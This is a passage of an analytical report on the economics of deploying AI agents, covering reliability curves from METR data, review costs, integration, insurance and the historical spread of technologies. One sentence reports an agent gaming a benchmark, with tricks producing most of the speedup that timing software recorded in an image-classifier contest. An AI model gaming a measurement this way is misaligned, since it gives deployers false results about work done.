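METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success, well below these figures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR's task set is too small to measure horizons at 95% or above with confidence. To estimate them, forecasters have to make assumptions about how agents fail.

The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

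p = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. This pattern can arise when a task consists of many steps in a row and failing any step ruins the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The best public models in METR's November update reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. On Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

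Ord has since changed his mind. A reanalysis of METR's data added a second number, k, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is called a Weibull curve. When k is 1, it matches the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into the task. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The k values for models had changed little as models improved. An agent with a low k does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones.

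A third approach treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's, and the attempt as a match between agent and task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* argues that this explains the data about as well as a constant failure rate. In its simplest form the chance of success is T/(T + t), which is METR's curve with β set to 1. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the three approaches give:

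| Model | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 13% |
| Difficulty rating | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 14% |

METR measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would mean 4.5 to 6.8 hours here. This fits the second and third rows better than the first. Nobody has the data to choose among the rows at 99%. The 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

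The choice of failure curve changes the forecast of when agents can work alone. In the worked example, an agent is worth using with review at 79% success and without review at 98.8%. If the failure rate is constant, the agent's time horizon must grow about twentyfold to get from the first threshold to the second on the same task, which takes roughly 19 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. With the Weibull curve, it must grow about 150-fold, which takes two and a half years.

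However, neither curve shows how the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the failure rate can appear to fall only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. About 25% of its attempts fail in the first hour, but only 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, because most of those are on easy tasks. The failure rate hasn't fallen on any single task. Running the agent several times on each task can help distinguish a real fall from the effect of mixing tasks. Zhao cites other researchers who did this with METR's data and found k above 1, meaning that agents become more likely to fail as they go on.

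Even this correction assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open models, and it was false each time. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first steps too, in large part because the longer task came with longer lists to read.

A deployer who needs 99% reliability can't use a curve fitted at 50% to tell whether an agent meets that standard, and testing it directly is expensive. It takes about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. This is affordable for a task that comes up thousands of times a year, but impractical for a month-long project.

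### Do falling prices help?

Stakenborg, in *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, built a cost model on both of Ord's curves. A deployer reruns the agent until an attempt succeeds, and a person reviews every attempt. In the base case, running the agent costs $17.60 for each hour of human work it attempts, or about 12% of a person's $150. A review takes 20% of the time the person would have needed for the task. The agent is then cheaper than a person if

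12% + 20% < p

or whenever it succeeds more than 32% of the time. (The threshold is the same if a person takes over after the first failure, so it doesn't depend on retries working.) Since p falls as tasks get longer, there is a longest task for which the agent is worth using.

Stakenborg argues that cheaper computing can do little to move this boundary. The price only multiplies the cost of an attempt, whereas the horizon is in the exponent that determines how many attempts the deployer needs. Her equations allow a direct test. With her starting horizon of five hours and k at 0.7, the longest task worth giving to the agent is:

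| | No review | Review takes 20% of the person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 25 hours | 10 hours |
| Running cost falls tenfold | 71 hours | 16 hours |
| Horizon doubles | 50 hours | 21 hours |

Without review, the claim is wrong. A tenfold price cut moves the boundary further than doubling the horizon does, or about as far if the failure rate is constant. In Stakenborg's own results without review, on an eight-hour task with a constant failure rate, her five-hour agent costs 1.6 times as much as a person at $1 per step, but 0.4 times as much at $0.25.

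When a person reviews the agent's work, she is mostly right. Free computing would extend the boundary only from 10 to 17 hours, because the deployer would still pay the reviewer. Cutting review from 20% to 10% of the person's time would extend it to 15 hours, nearly as far as a tenfold fall in running costs would. If running costs are already nearer 3% of a person's cost than 12%, price cuts would extend the boundary even less. Her review figure also looks reasonable, or even low, since GDPval's graders took 27% as long to assess the work as professionals took to do it.

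Stakenborg's dates now look too late. She assumed that horizons would double every seven months and reach 20 hours in April 2027, when week-long tasks would become worth giving to agents. The best horizons in METR's November update already exceeded 20 hours. If they carry over to the work she had in mind, her figures imply that tasks of up to about 55 hours, more than a working week, are now worth giving to agents.

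### Is human checking the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They therefore expect a growing gap between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check. In their view, products such as chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread first because people could check the output in seconds.

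They expect competition to push firms into deploying agents without checks, unless liability rules or insurers make the firms pay for hidden errors. They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine tasks, which agents are taking over. Senior staff also write down what they know in a form that firms can use to train the agents that replace them.

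Catalini and colleagues offer a theory, and they largely assume its central premise that human checking can't get much cheaper. Deployers have good reason to look for cheaper review, since the worked example shows how much they would gain from it. They can require agents to show their evidence, split long jobs into parts that are easier to inspect, or check a sample of the work. The argument is more convincing for long projects with vague goals, where a reviewer may have to redo much of the thinking to judge the result.

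AI can check an agent's work, and this works best when the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A test suite, a proof checker or a stopwatch isn't subject to an agent's misunderstandings, which helps to explain why coding agents succeeded commercially before most others. But the test has to measure what the deployer wants. In the image-classifier contest, for example, tricks produced most of the speedup that the timing software recorded for Fable 5.

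Models can also catch obvious defects in their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

Judging quality is harder, for people as well as models. The automated grader that OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On this evidence, a model is nearly as good as a second expert at judging which of two pieces of work is better. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader would catch the 3% of failures that are catastrophic, which a deployer most needs to catch.

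Catalini and colleagues object that a model checking another model may share its blind spots, and so create false confidence. Stakenborg's model can illustrate the possible effect. If an agent succeeds half the time, and an AI checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's catches 90% of its failures, about 91% of the work that passes is good. (Stakenborg's table lists 81%, which doesn't follow from her other figures.) If shared blind spots cut the catch rate to 45%, that share falls to about 64%.

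In the worked example, suppose a $5 AI check replaces the $100 human review and each missed failure costs $10,000. If the AI checker misses one failure in ten, as the person did, the agent needs to succeed only 72% of the time, compared with 79% under human review. If the checker misses 55% of failures, the agent needs to succeed 93% of the time. An agent with a success rate between 79% and 93% would then be worth deploying with human review but not with the AI check. Before switching, a deployer would need to measure how often the checker misses this agent's failures, since the checker's accuracy on other work could be misleading.

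### Knowing which work to check

Deployers can also save on review by checking only the doubtful cases, much as remote staff help a driverless car only when it gets stuck. To do this, they need a way to predict where the agent will fail.

An agent with a high average score may not get the same question right every time. Suppose an agent gets 97% of a set of easy questions right on one try, but only 86% right every time over several tries. If it always failed the same questions, the second figure would also be 97%. The gap means that it gets at least 11% of the questions right on some tries and wrong on others, so one correct answer doesn't show that it will get that question right again.

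On METR's tasks, an agent's failures are fairly consistent across attempts at the same task. Zhao cites an analysis in which an agent's attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A deployer with a recurring task of this kind can learn from a few trials whether the agent can do it.

When every case is different, the agent's own confidence may help. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent had to work out whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. Verdicts above a confidence threshold went through without review, and the rest went to a person. The accuracy of the whole arrangement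 is

c × a + (1 − c) × 0.9

where c is the share of verdicts that go through unreviewed, a is how often those are right, and 0.9 is how often the human reviewer gets a case right. Chatrath and colleagues set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that the arrangement was right at least 76% of the time.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was likely to be wrong. About 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no relation to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence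 levels, and the only usable threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

Some of the differences in review rates arose by chance from where the thresholds fell. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate when Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen had no threshold close to the target and Chatrath and colleagues had to use one that was stricter than necessary. This doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5's setup was more accurate and also needed less review.

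The results depend on the assumption that human reviewers are right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify if reviewers were right less than about 80% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify at 68%. A target of 76% is low for medical work. When Chatrath and colleagues raised it to 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases.

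## What does it cost to fit an agent into an organisation?

Connecting an agent to an organisation's data, systems and procedures can take several times as much work as building the agent. At one hospital group, this took over 80% of a project's effort, while running the agent cost about two cents per document. The cost of connecting an agent is mostly one-off, so an agent that would lose money at a small firm can pay for itself at a large one with thousands of similar tasks a year.

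### What one firm would pay to automate a task

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues published the first estimate to go from what a task requires to whether a firm would pay to automate it. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of language models.

Researchers picked 414 tasks in non-farm businesses from the US government's task database that a vision system could do, such as inspecting products for defects. They surveyed people who knew the jobs, with about nine answers per task, to learn how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more examples. They used earlier experiments to estimate how much data and computing a system would need to reach that accuracy. They then added engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, and compared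 the total over five years with what firms of each size pay people to do the task.

The study's example is a bakery where checking ingredients makes up about 6% of the work of five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, which is worth roughly $65,000 over five years at the study's 5% discount rate. The engineering alone would cost $2.9 million, so the bakery would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover it.

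Most firms are in the bakery's position. About 36% of US jobs include at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8% include one that the employer would gain from automating. The tasks worth automating account for 23% of the pay for exposed work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The economist Daron Acemoglu later used the 23% figure in a forecast of AI's effect on productivity.

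Changing one assumption at a time, to cheaper data, cheaper engineering or lower accuracy requirements, raised the share from 23% to no more than 33%. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which cost $165,000 to start and $122,840 a year. The share rose to 49%, but the bakery would still need about 55 bakers.

These estimates rest on limited data. The engineering costs come from a single project, which built a system to predict time series, not to interpret images. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, a range where the study had no cost data and extrapolated. The study also considers only systems that match a worker's accuracy and replace the worker on the whole task, so it leaves out cheaper systems that would do part of the job.

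### When many firms share one system

If a single system could do each task for the whole US economy, 88% of the exposed work would be worth automating. The technology is the same in both cases, but the development cost is spread over far more workers. For each customer of a shared service, the cost is

F / N + c

where F is the cost of developing the system, N is the number of customers, and c is what it costs to sell the system to one customer and fit it to that customer's work. If c were zero, a vendor could cover $2.9 million of engineering by selling to 44 bakeries like the one in the example. If c were $50,000, the vendor would need 186. If c were above $65,000, no number of customers would be enough.

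Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors would reach this scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share the data a vendor needs, and many potential customers won't buy. In their simulations, the automated share took decades to approach its maximum if the scale of shared services grew by 5% a year. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings paper by some of the same researchers, calls the remaining work of adapting a general system to one user's needs "last mile" customisation. It warns that cheaper computing may not help much if the costs of data and staff fall more slowly.

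### Why doing part of a task can be cheapest

A firm can build a system less accurate than its workers and have people do what the system can't. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much of the same team, models this by letting each firm choose how accurate a system to build.

The best choice depends on how quickly costs rise as performance approaches perfection. Li and colleagues trained a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a formula to the results. For a task with two categories, such as "defective" and "fine", a small system could replace about 80% of the labour. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times larger, the share rose only to 91%.

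The figures below are illustrative. They show the total cost of a task over a system's life for firms that would otherwise pay people $100,000, $1 million or $10 million to do it.

| Share automated | Cost of system | $100,000 of labour | $1 million of labour | $10 million of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $220,000 | $400,000 | $2,200,000 |
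| 90% | $280,000 | $290,000 | $380,000 | $1,280,000 |
| 100% | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |

The smallest firm should keep its workers. The middle firm should automate 90% of the task, because automating the last tenth would cost $420,000 and save only $100,000 in wages. The largest firm should automate the whole task, because automating the last tenth would save it $1 million in wages.

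Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the occupations. If each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of exposed pay is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. This total isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because Li and colleagues count only the visual part of each task and measure task difficulty differently.

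If firms in an industry share systems, the total rises to 96.7%, and with one system per task for the whole economy it reaches 99.6%. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that 99.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, but their results support this mainly where each firm builds its own system. Even the partly automated systems shared within an industry do 93% of the visual work on average.

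The method probably also overstates how much partial automation saves. It assumes that the time a person spends on a task is proportional to the uncertainty left after the system has done its part. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, and a system narrows the list to five. By the formula, the system has done about 74% of the work, but the zoologist may spend most of their time telling the last five species apart. Li and colleagues base this assumption partly on reaction-time experiments from the 1950s, in which people took longer to respond when they had more options, but these experiments are weak evidence about jobs that take minutes or hours.

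### From training a model to connecting one

General agents avoid much of the cost in these studies because someone else has already paid to train the model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents or piloted them with real users. Fourteen used models as the developer supplied them. Several teams avoided further training because they would have to repeat it whenever the model changed. The teams also described running costs as negligible next to the pay of the experts whose time the agents saved.

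Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to adapt more easily than vision models, but thought many firms would still have to train them on specialised knowledge, such as details of their own products. Nine of Pan's teams instead built agents that look up information as they work. The two computer-vision percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much office work is worth giving to agents today. The formula for shared services is more useful. Millions of customers share the cost of a general agent's model, so F / N is small and c is most of what a deployer pays to get started.

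Fitting an agent into an organisation can cost a lot even if nobody trains a model. Seventeen of the 20 teams wrote their own software around the model instead of using an off-the-shelf framework. Some needed to fit the agent to their own databases and equipment, and some had security policies that banned outside code. In five cases, old systems and existing security or compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

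*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a class of tasks where access to systems is the bottleneck. A support agent may be able to answer a customer's question easily once it has the account record, but somebody has to connect it to the customer database and make sure it can't show one customer another's details. An agent that checks prescriptions needs access to a list of the patient's current medicines and to the pharmacy's rules.

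The connections also need maintenance. Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model could break an agent if the team had tuned its instructions and tests to the old one, so some teams kept both models running. Costs can also be hard to budget for. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports that Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consultancy, said the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another. If the cheapest run cost 1% of what a person would charge, the most expensive could cost 30%. A deployer would then need spending limits and someone to monitor them. Hämäläinen still thought it was harder to redesign the work around the agent.

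### A hospital's experience

*A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these costs. The paper describes a project at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and reports interviews with 21 people who worked on it. The project's agent searches the notes of cancer patients on immunotherapy for harmful side effects, which doctors often mention only in free text. The agent proposes a severity grade with supporting evidence, and a person checks the result.

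They estimate that less than 20% of the effort went into prompts and model development. The rest went into getting the data, testing the agent, making the financial case, watching for changes in its behaviour and getting approval. Running the agent cost about $2 per 100 notes, so $100,000 would pay for it to read five million. The hospital had been spending a six-figure sum each year on people who searched records for research, so a cheaper model would have barely affected whether the project was worth doing.

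Testing took a long time because nobody had a reliable set of right answers. Two people labelled each note and a cancer specialist settled disagreements, which took about six months. The finished agent found 84% of the side effects, and 95% of those it reported were real. Later, the team ran it for three months without showing its alerts to doctors outside the project. The labelling and this trial alone took about nine months. If METR's time horizons double every 131 days, they would roughly quadruple over that period.

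Vendors kept changing their tools, so the project team had to rework parts of the system every few months, and it had to test each new model or prompt. In the vision studies, by contrast, most of the integration cost comes from building a system once and then paying a steady amount for upkeep. Frequent rework also gives other organisations a reason to wait until the tools change less often.

The team saved money by dropping its plan to process notes in real time. Staff had 96 hours to register a patient with a side effect, so the team could use the hospital's existing research database, which updated every 24 to 36 hours, instead of building its own live connection. The hospital had also paid for secure cloud systems and set up a board to approve AI projects. A hospital without these would pay more for its first agent, though later agents could share them.

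Gallifant and colleagues also warn against treating time saved as money saved. If an agent cuts the time a clinician spends on a task by 10%, the hospital doesn't necessarily cut costs by 10% or treat more patients. It benefits financially only if it finds something useful for the clinician to do with that time.

### Why similar projects take weeks or years

Evidence from other industries also suggests that organisations spend much of their effort changing how they work. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations, mostly through interviews. Of the answers about what had been hardest to fix, 77% concerned data quality, redesigning processes or getting people to change how they worked. In 61% of cases the organisation had already had an AI project fail, and the successful project's accounts usually leave out that cost.

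At a logistics company, seven people processed over 100,000 repair invoices a year, which arrived by email, fax and phone. Before automating anything, the company had to sort through about 750 invoice templates, most of which were repetitive. Its experts then reviewed thousands of the system's outputs on top of their usual work, and the company's president checked progress every week. The system went into use after eight weeks with 85% accuracy, and the team shrank from seven to two. The company puts the value at over $1 million. Five clerks' pay probably wouldn't reach that in a year, so the figure presumably includes other gains or several years of savings.

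The same kind of project can take far longer at one company than at another. A technology company redesigned its customer support around AI in six months, while an executive at a large bank said such projects took the bank several years. Pereira and colleagues attribute the gap to the organisations rather than the models. Projects went faster where an executive removed obstacles, where staff wanted the system, or where the company could build on an earlier one. According to research they cite, firms may spend up to $10 on training and reorganisation for every $1 they spend on technology, much as factories had to rearrange their work to benefit from electric motors.

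The study included only deployments that had already succeeded, so every model in it was good enough for its job, and the sample can't show that models no longer matter. The finding that security requirements didn't stop any of the projects has the same problem, since a project that security staff had stopped couldn't have been in the sample. The study is better evidence of what successful deployers had to do than of how often others fail.

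### How much work justifies the set-up?

Suppose that a person charges $400 for a task, while an agent's attempt costs $12 and a review costs $100, as in the earlier worked example. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the reviewer catches every failure, the average cost is $152, a saving of $248 per task. Now add $500,000 to connect the agent and $100,000 a year to maintain the connection, with the whole arrangement lasting three years. These two costs are also illustrative. The organisation needs this many tasks a year to break even:

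| | Tasks needed per year |
|---|---|
| Base case | 1,080 |
| Running the agent is free | 1,030 |
| The agent never fails, but still gets reviewed | 930 |
| Review costs half as much | 890 |
| Set-up and maintenance cost half as much | 540 |

Halving the integration cost would halve the amount of work an organisation needs to make an agent worthwhile, whereas free computing or a perfect agent would reduce that amount only slightly. Large organisations may therefore start using agents years before small ones, even for tasks that agents can already do reliably. Small firms may have to wait for a vendor to sell the integration ready-made, for example as part of their accounting software.

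Better models could also lower the integration cost, which is the strongest reason to expect shorter delays than in the past. Pereira and colleagues describe a financial technology company that used a coding agent to move millions of lines of old code to a modern system in weeks. They also found that language models could clean up much of the messy data that people expected to block projects. If agents can write the connections, test them and repair them after each update, much of the $500,000 could disappear. Managers would still have to decide which records an agent may see, what it may do without asking, and who is responsible for the results.

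### Liability, insurance and sector rules

An agent's mistakes can cost the deployer more than the same mistakes by an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but an agent that gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer could create thousands of such claims.

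Insurance often covers employees' mistakes but may not cover an agent's. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses for 2026 that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads to a $1 million claim, whether a person or an agent does it. If the firm's policy covers the person but excludes the agent, switching to the agent adds an expected $100 per task in uninsured losses. In the example above, the saving per task falls from $248 to $148, and the break-even point rises from 1,080 tasks a year to about 1,800. A small firm might decide not to switch even at that volume, because a single uninsured claim could bankrupt it.

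A more reliable model would reduce these losses, but the insurer needs enough evidence before it changes its terms. An agent that has just become safer than a person may therefore remain uninsured for some time.

Some rules require a person to be involved however good the agent is. An executive at a healthcare AI company told Pereira and colleagues that doctors legally have to review every note its system writes. Even if the agent were free and flawless, someone would still have to pay for that review. Doctors may review faster as they come to trust the system, but a doctor who barely reads the notes offers less protection. The agent could work alone only if the rule changed.

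Other requirements affect where an agent can run and who may see its data. Some of Pan's teams used open models because regulations stopped them from sharing sensitive data with an outside provider. In about a fifth of Pereira's cases, regulation and compliance slowed the project. But once an organisation has met such requirements, later projects can often reuse the work. Some of the companies could then give AI systems sensitive data that had been off limits.

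In medicine, even a vendor with thousands of customers can't spread all the evaluation cost among them. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, advises hospitals to judge whether each AI product is safe and effective for their own patients and workflows. The advice isn't legally binding, but a hospital that ignored it might struggle to defend itself after an accident. The method Chatrath and colleagues used for audits of patient records likewise qualifies an agent for one workflow, using cases with known answers. If each hospital needs six months to label such cases, as Mass General Brigham did, a vendor could have a working product years before most hospitals use it.

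## How long did earlier technologies take to spread once they worked?

Most technologies that caught on took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Friction explains part of this, because some firms that would have gained from switching took years to do it. But many people were right to wait, because the technology wasn't yet worth its cost to them. These two explanations lead to different forecasts for agents, because agents' costs and abilities change much faster than organisations do.

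### What the averages measure

The range of 15 to 30 years comes from a survey of 265 innovations cited in Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, which also gives some individual cases. Steam locomotives took 54 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and diesel locomotives took 25. Hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years and required no dramatic change in how farmers worked.

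*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in each country. This lag averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Newer technologies were adopted sooner after their invention than older ones, which is some reason to expect agents to spread faster than tractors did.

Neither average can simply be added to the date when an agent first does a task. The 10-to-90% figure leaves out the years before a technology reaches 10%. The 45-year average starts at invention, when a technology may barely work, and includes slow arrivals in poor countries. Looking at individual technologies helps show what the delays consisted of.

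### The spinning jenny

The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the 1760s, let one person spin cotton on many spindles at once. By 1788 Britain had about 20,000 jennies. France, the other large cotton producer in Europe, had about 900 in 1790, mostly in factories with state support. French officials knew about the machine by 1771, when a government inspector sent his son to Lancashire for one, and they promoted copies of it.

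Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that French spinners were right to refuse. His central case is a woman who spins at home for 40% of a full working year of 250 days. A jenny with 24 spindles triples what she produces per hour, so she can do the same work in 67 fewer days a year. Converted into days of a spinner's pay, his figures are:

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
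| Price of a jenny | 134 days | 311 days |
| Work saved per year | 67 days | 67 days |
| Maintenance per year | 13 days | 31 days |
| Net saving over the jenny's ten-year life | 532 days | 356 days |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15% a year, so the spinning jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% in India, where wages were even lower. That figure is conjectural, because nobody recorded what a jenny would have cost there.

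Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to Allen's assumption that a spinner with a jenny would produce the same amount of yarn in far fewer hours. They find that without it, the jenny would have been profitable in France too. If a French spinner kept her old hours and tripled her output, she would earn an extra 200 days' pay a year, and the jenny would pay for itself in less than two years. This assumes that merchants had enough cotton to give her and kept paying the same rate per pound, which they might not have done if all her neighbours had bought jennies too.

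If the objection is right, something other than cost held the French back, and Allen's best-known example is a case of friction. The same question arises with agents. An agent that isn't worth the set-up cost to a firm that wants only to do its current work more cheaply may be worth it to a firm that could sell three times as much work.

### Tractors

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, slowly in the 1920s and quickly in the 1940s and 1950s. The price of a tractor doesn't explain the timing, because it was about the same in both periods after adjusting for inflation. Many historians concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. One study of the Corn Belt estimated that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one.

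Manuelli and Seshadri disagree, because tractor quality and farm wages had also changed. By their index, the quality of a new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so the same money bought a much better machine. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses required more labour than tractors, so they were a reasonable choice while wages were low.

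To test this, they built a model in which farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour each year, with no delays. Given actual prices and wages, the model closely follows the slow start and later surge in tractor adoption. If wages had stayed at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. If tractor quality had stayed at its 1910 level, it predicts a severe shortfall.

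The fit is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match tractor use in both 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests it. They also let farmers rent any amount of tractor time and averaged prices over five years, which they say partly stands in for adjustment costs. So friction isn't needed to explain the tractor's slow spread, but there may still have been some.

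### Telephone switching

In 1889, an undertaker in Kansas City invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had followed the technology closely. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines the company partly because these advantages rule out many of the usual explanations for slow adoption.

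For part of the first 30 years, automatic switches weren't good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no better service than operators gave. The machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In this report's terms, automatic switching wasn't technically feasible for a large city in 1889, so counting from that year overstates the lag.

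The other obstacle was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, and helped callers who didn't know a number. Telephone numbers in large cities also relied on an operator, because they began with the name of an exchange, which the caller said aloud. Callers couldn't dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the digits. AT&T also needed new handsets, directories and wiring, and it had to teach the public to dial and get regulators' approval to change its prices.

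Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why automating one such task can lose money. Each of the firm's activities combines a task of its own, such as billing, with the shared task of connecting calls. Automating either task saves an amount a. The activity also costs b less when both tasks use the same method, because manual billing fits manual switching and automatic billing fits automatic switching. The running cost of an activity is then:

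- 1 − b if both tasks are manual
- 1 − a if the firm automates only call switching
- 1 − 2a − b if it automates both

Suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.15. Automating only the switching raises the cost from 0.85 to 0.90, even though the machine is cheaper than an operator. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for new equipment in every activity at once. A trial that automates only one task could therefore make a technology look useless when a full redesign would be profitable.

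This may explain why AT&T started late, but not why it took another 59 years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of that time to the size of local markets. An exchange with n subscribers may have to make any of n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators therefore became very expensive in big cities, while a small town needed only a few. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones. The last manual exchange served an island of about 2,000 people.

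Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephone exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different rules from AT&T's. AT&T's history might therefore be relevant to other firms, even though a regulated monopoly could have less reason to hurry. Regulators also let AT&T charge more when it invested in equipment, which if anything gave it a reason to automate.

AT&T's engineers expected machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half when dial service arrived, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew. People still had to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

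### Electric motors

Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. Steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery in US factories around 1900, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1929, electric motors supplied 78%.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first factories to use electricity mostly swapped the engine for a motor and kept the shafts. Later, they gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally put a motor on every machine. Without shafts, a firm could use a lighter, single-storey building and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

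Most of the benefit came with these later changes. Between 1919 and 1929, US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces this surge to electrification and to simultaneous changes in the labour market.

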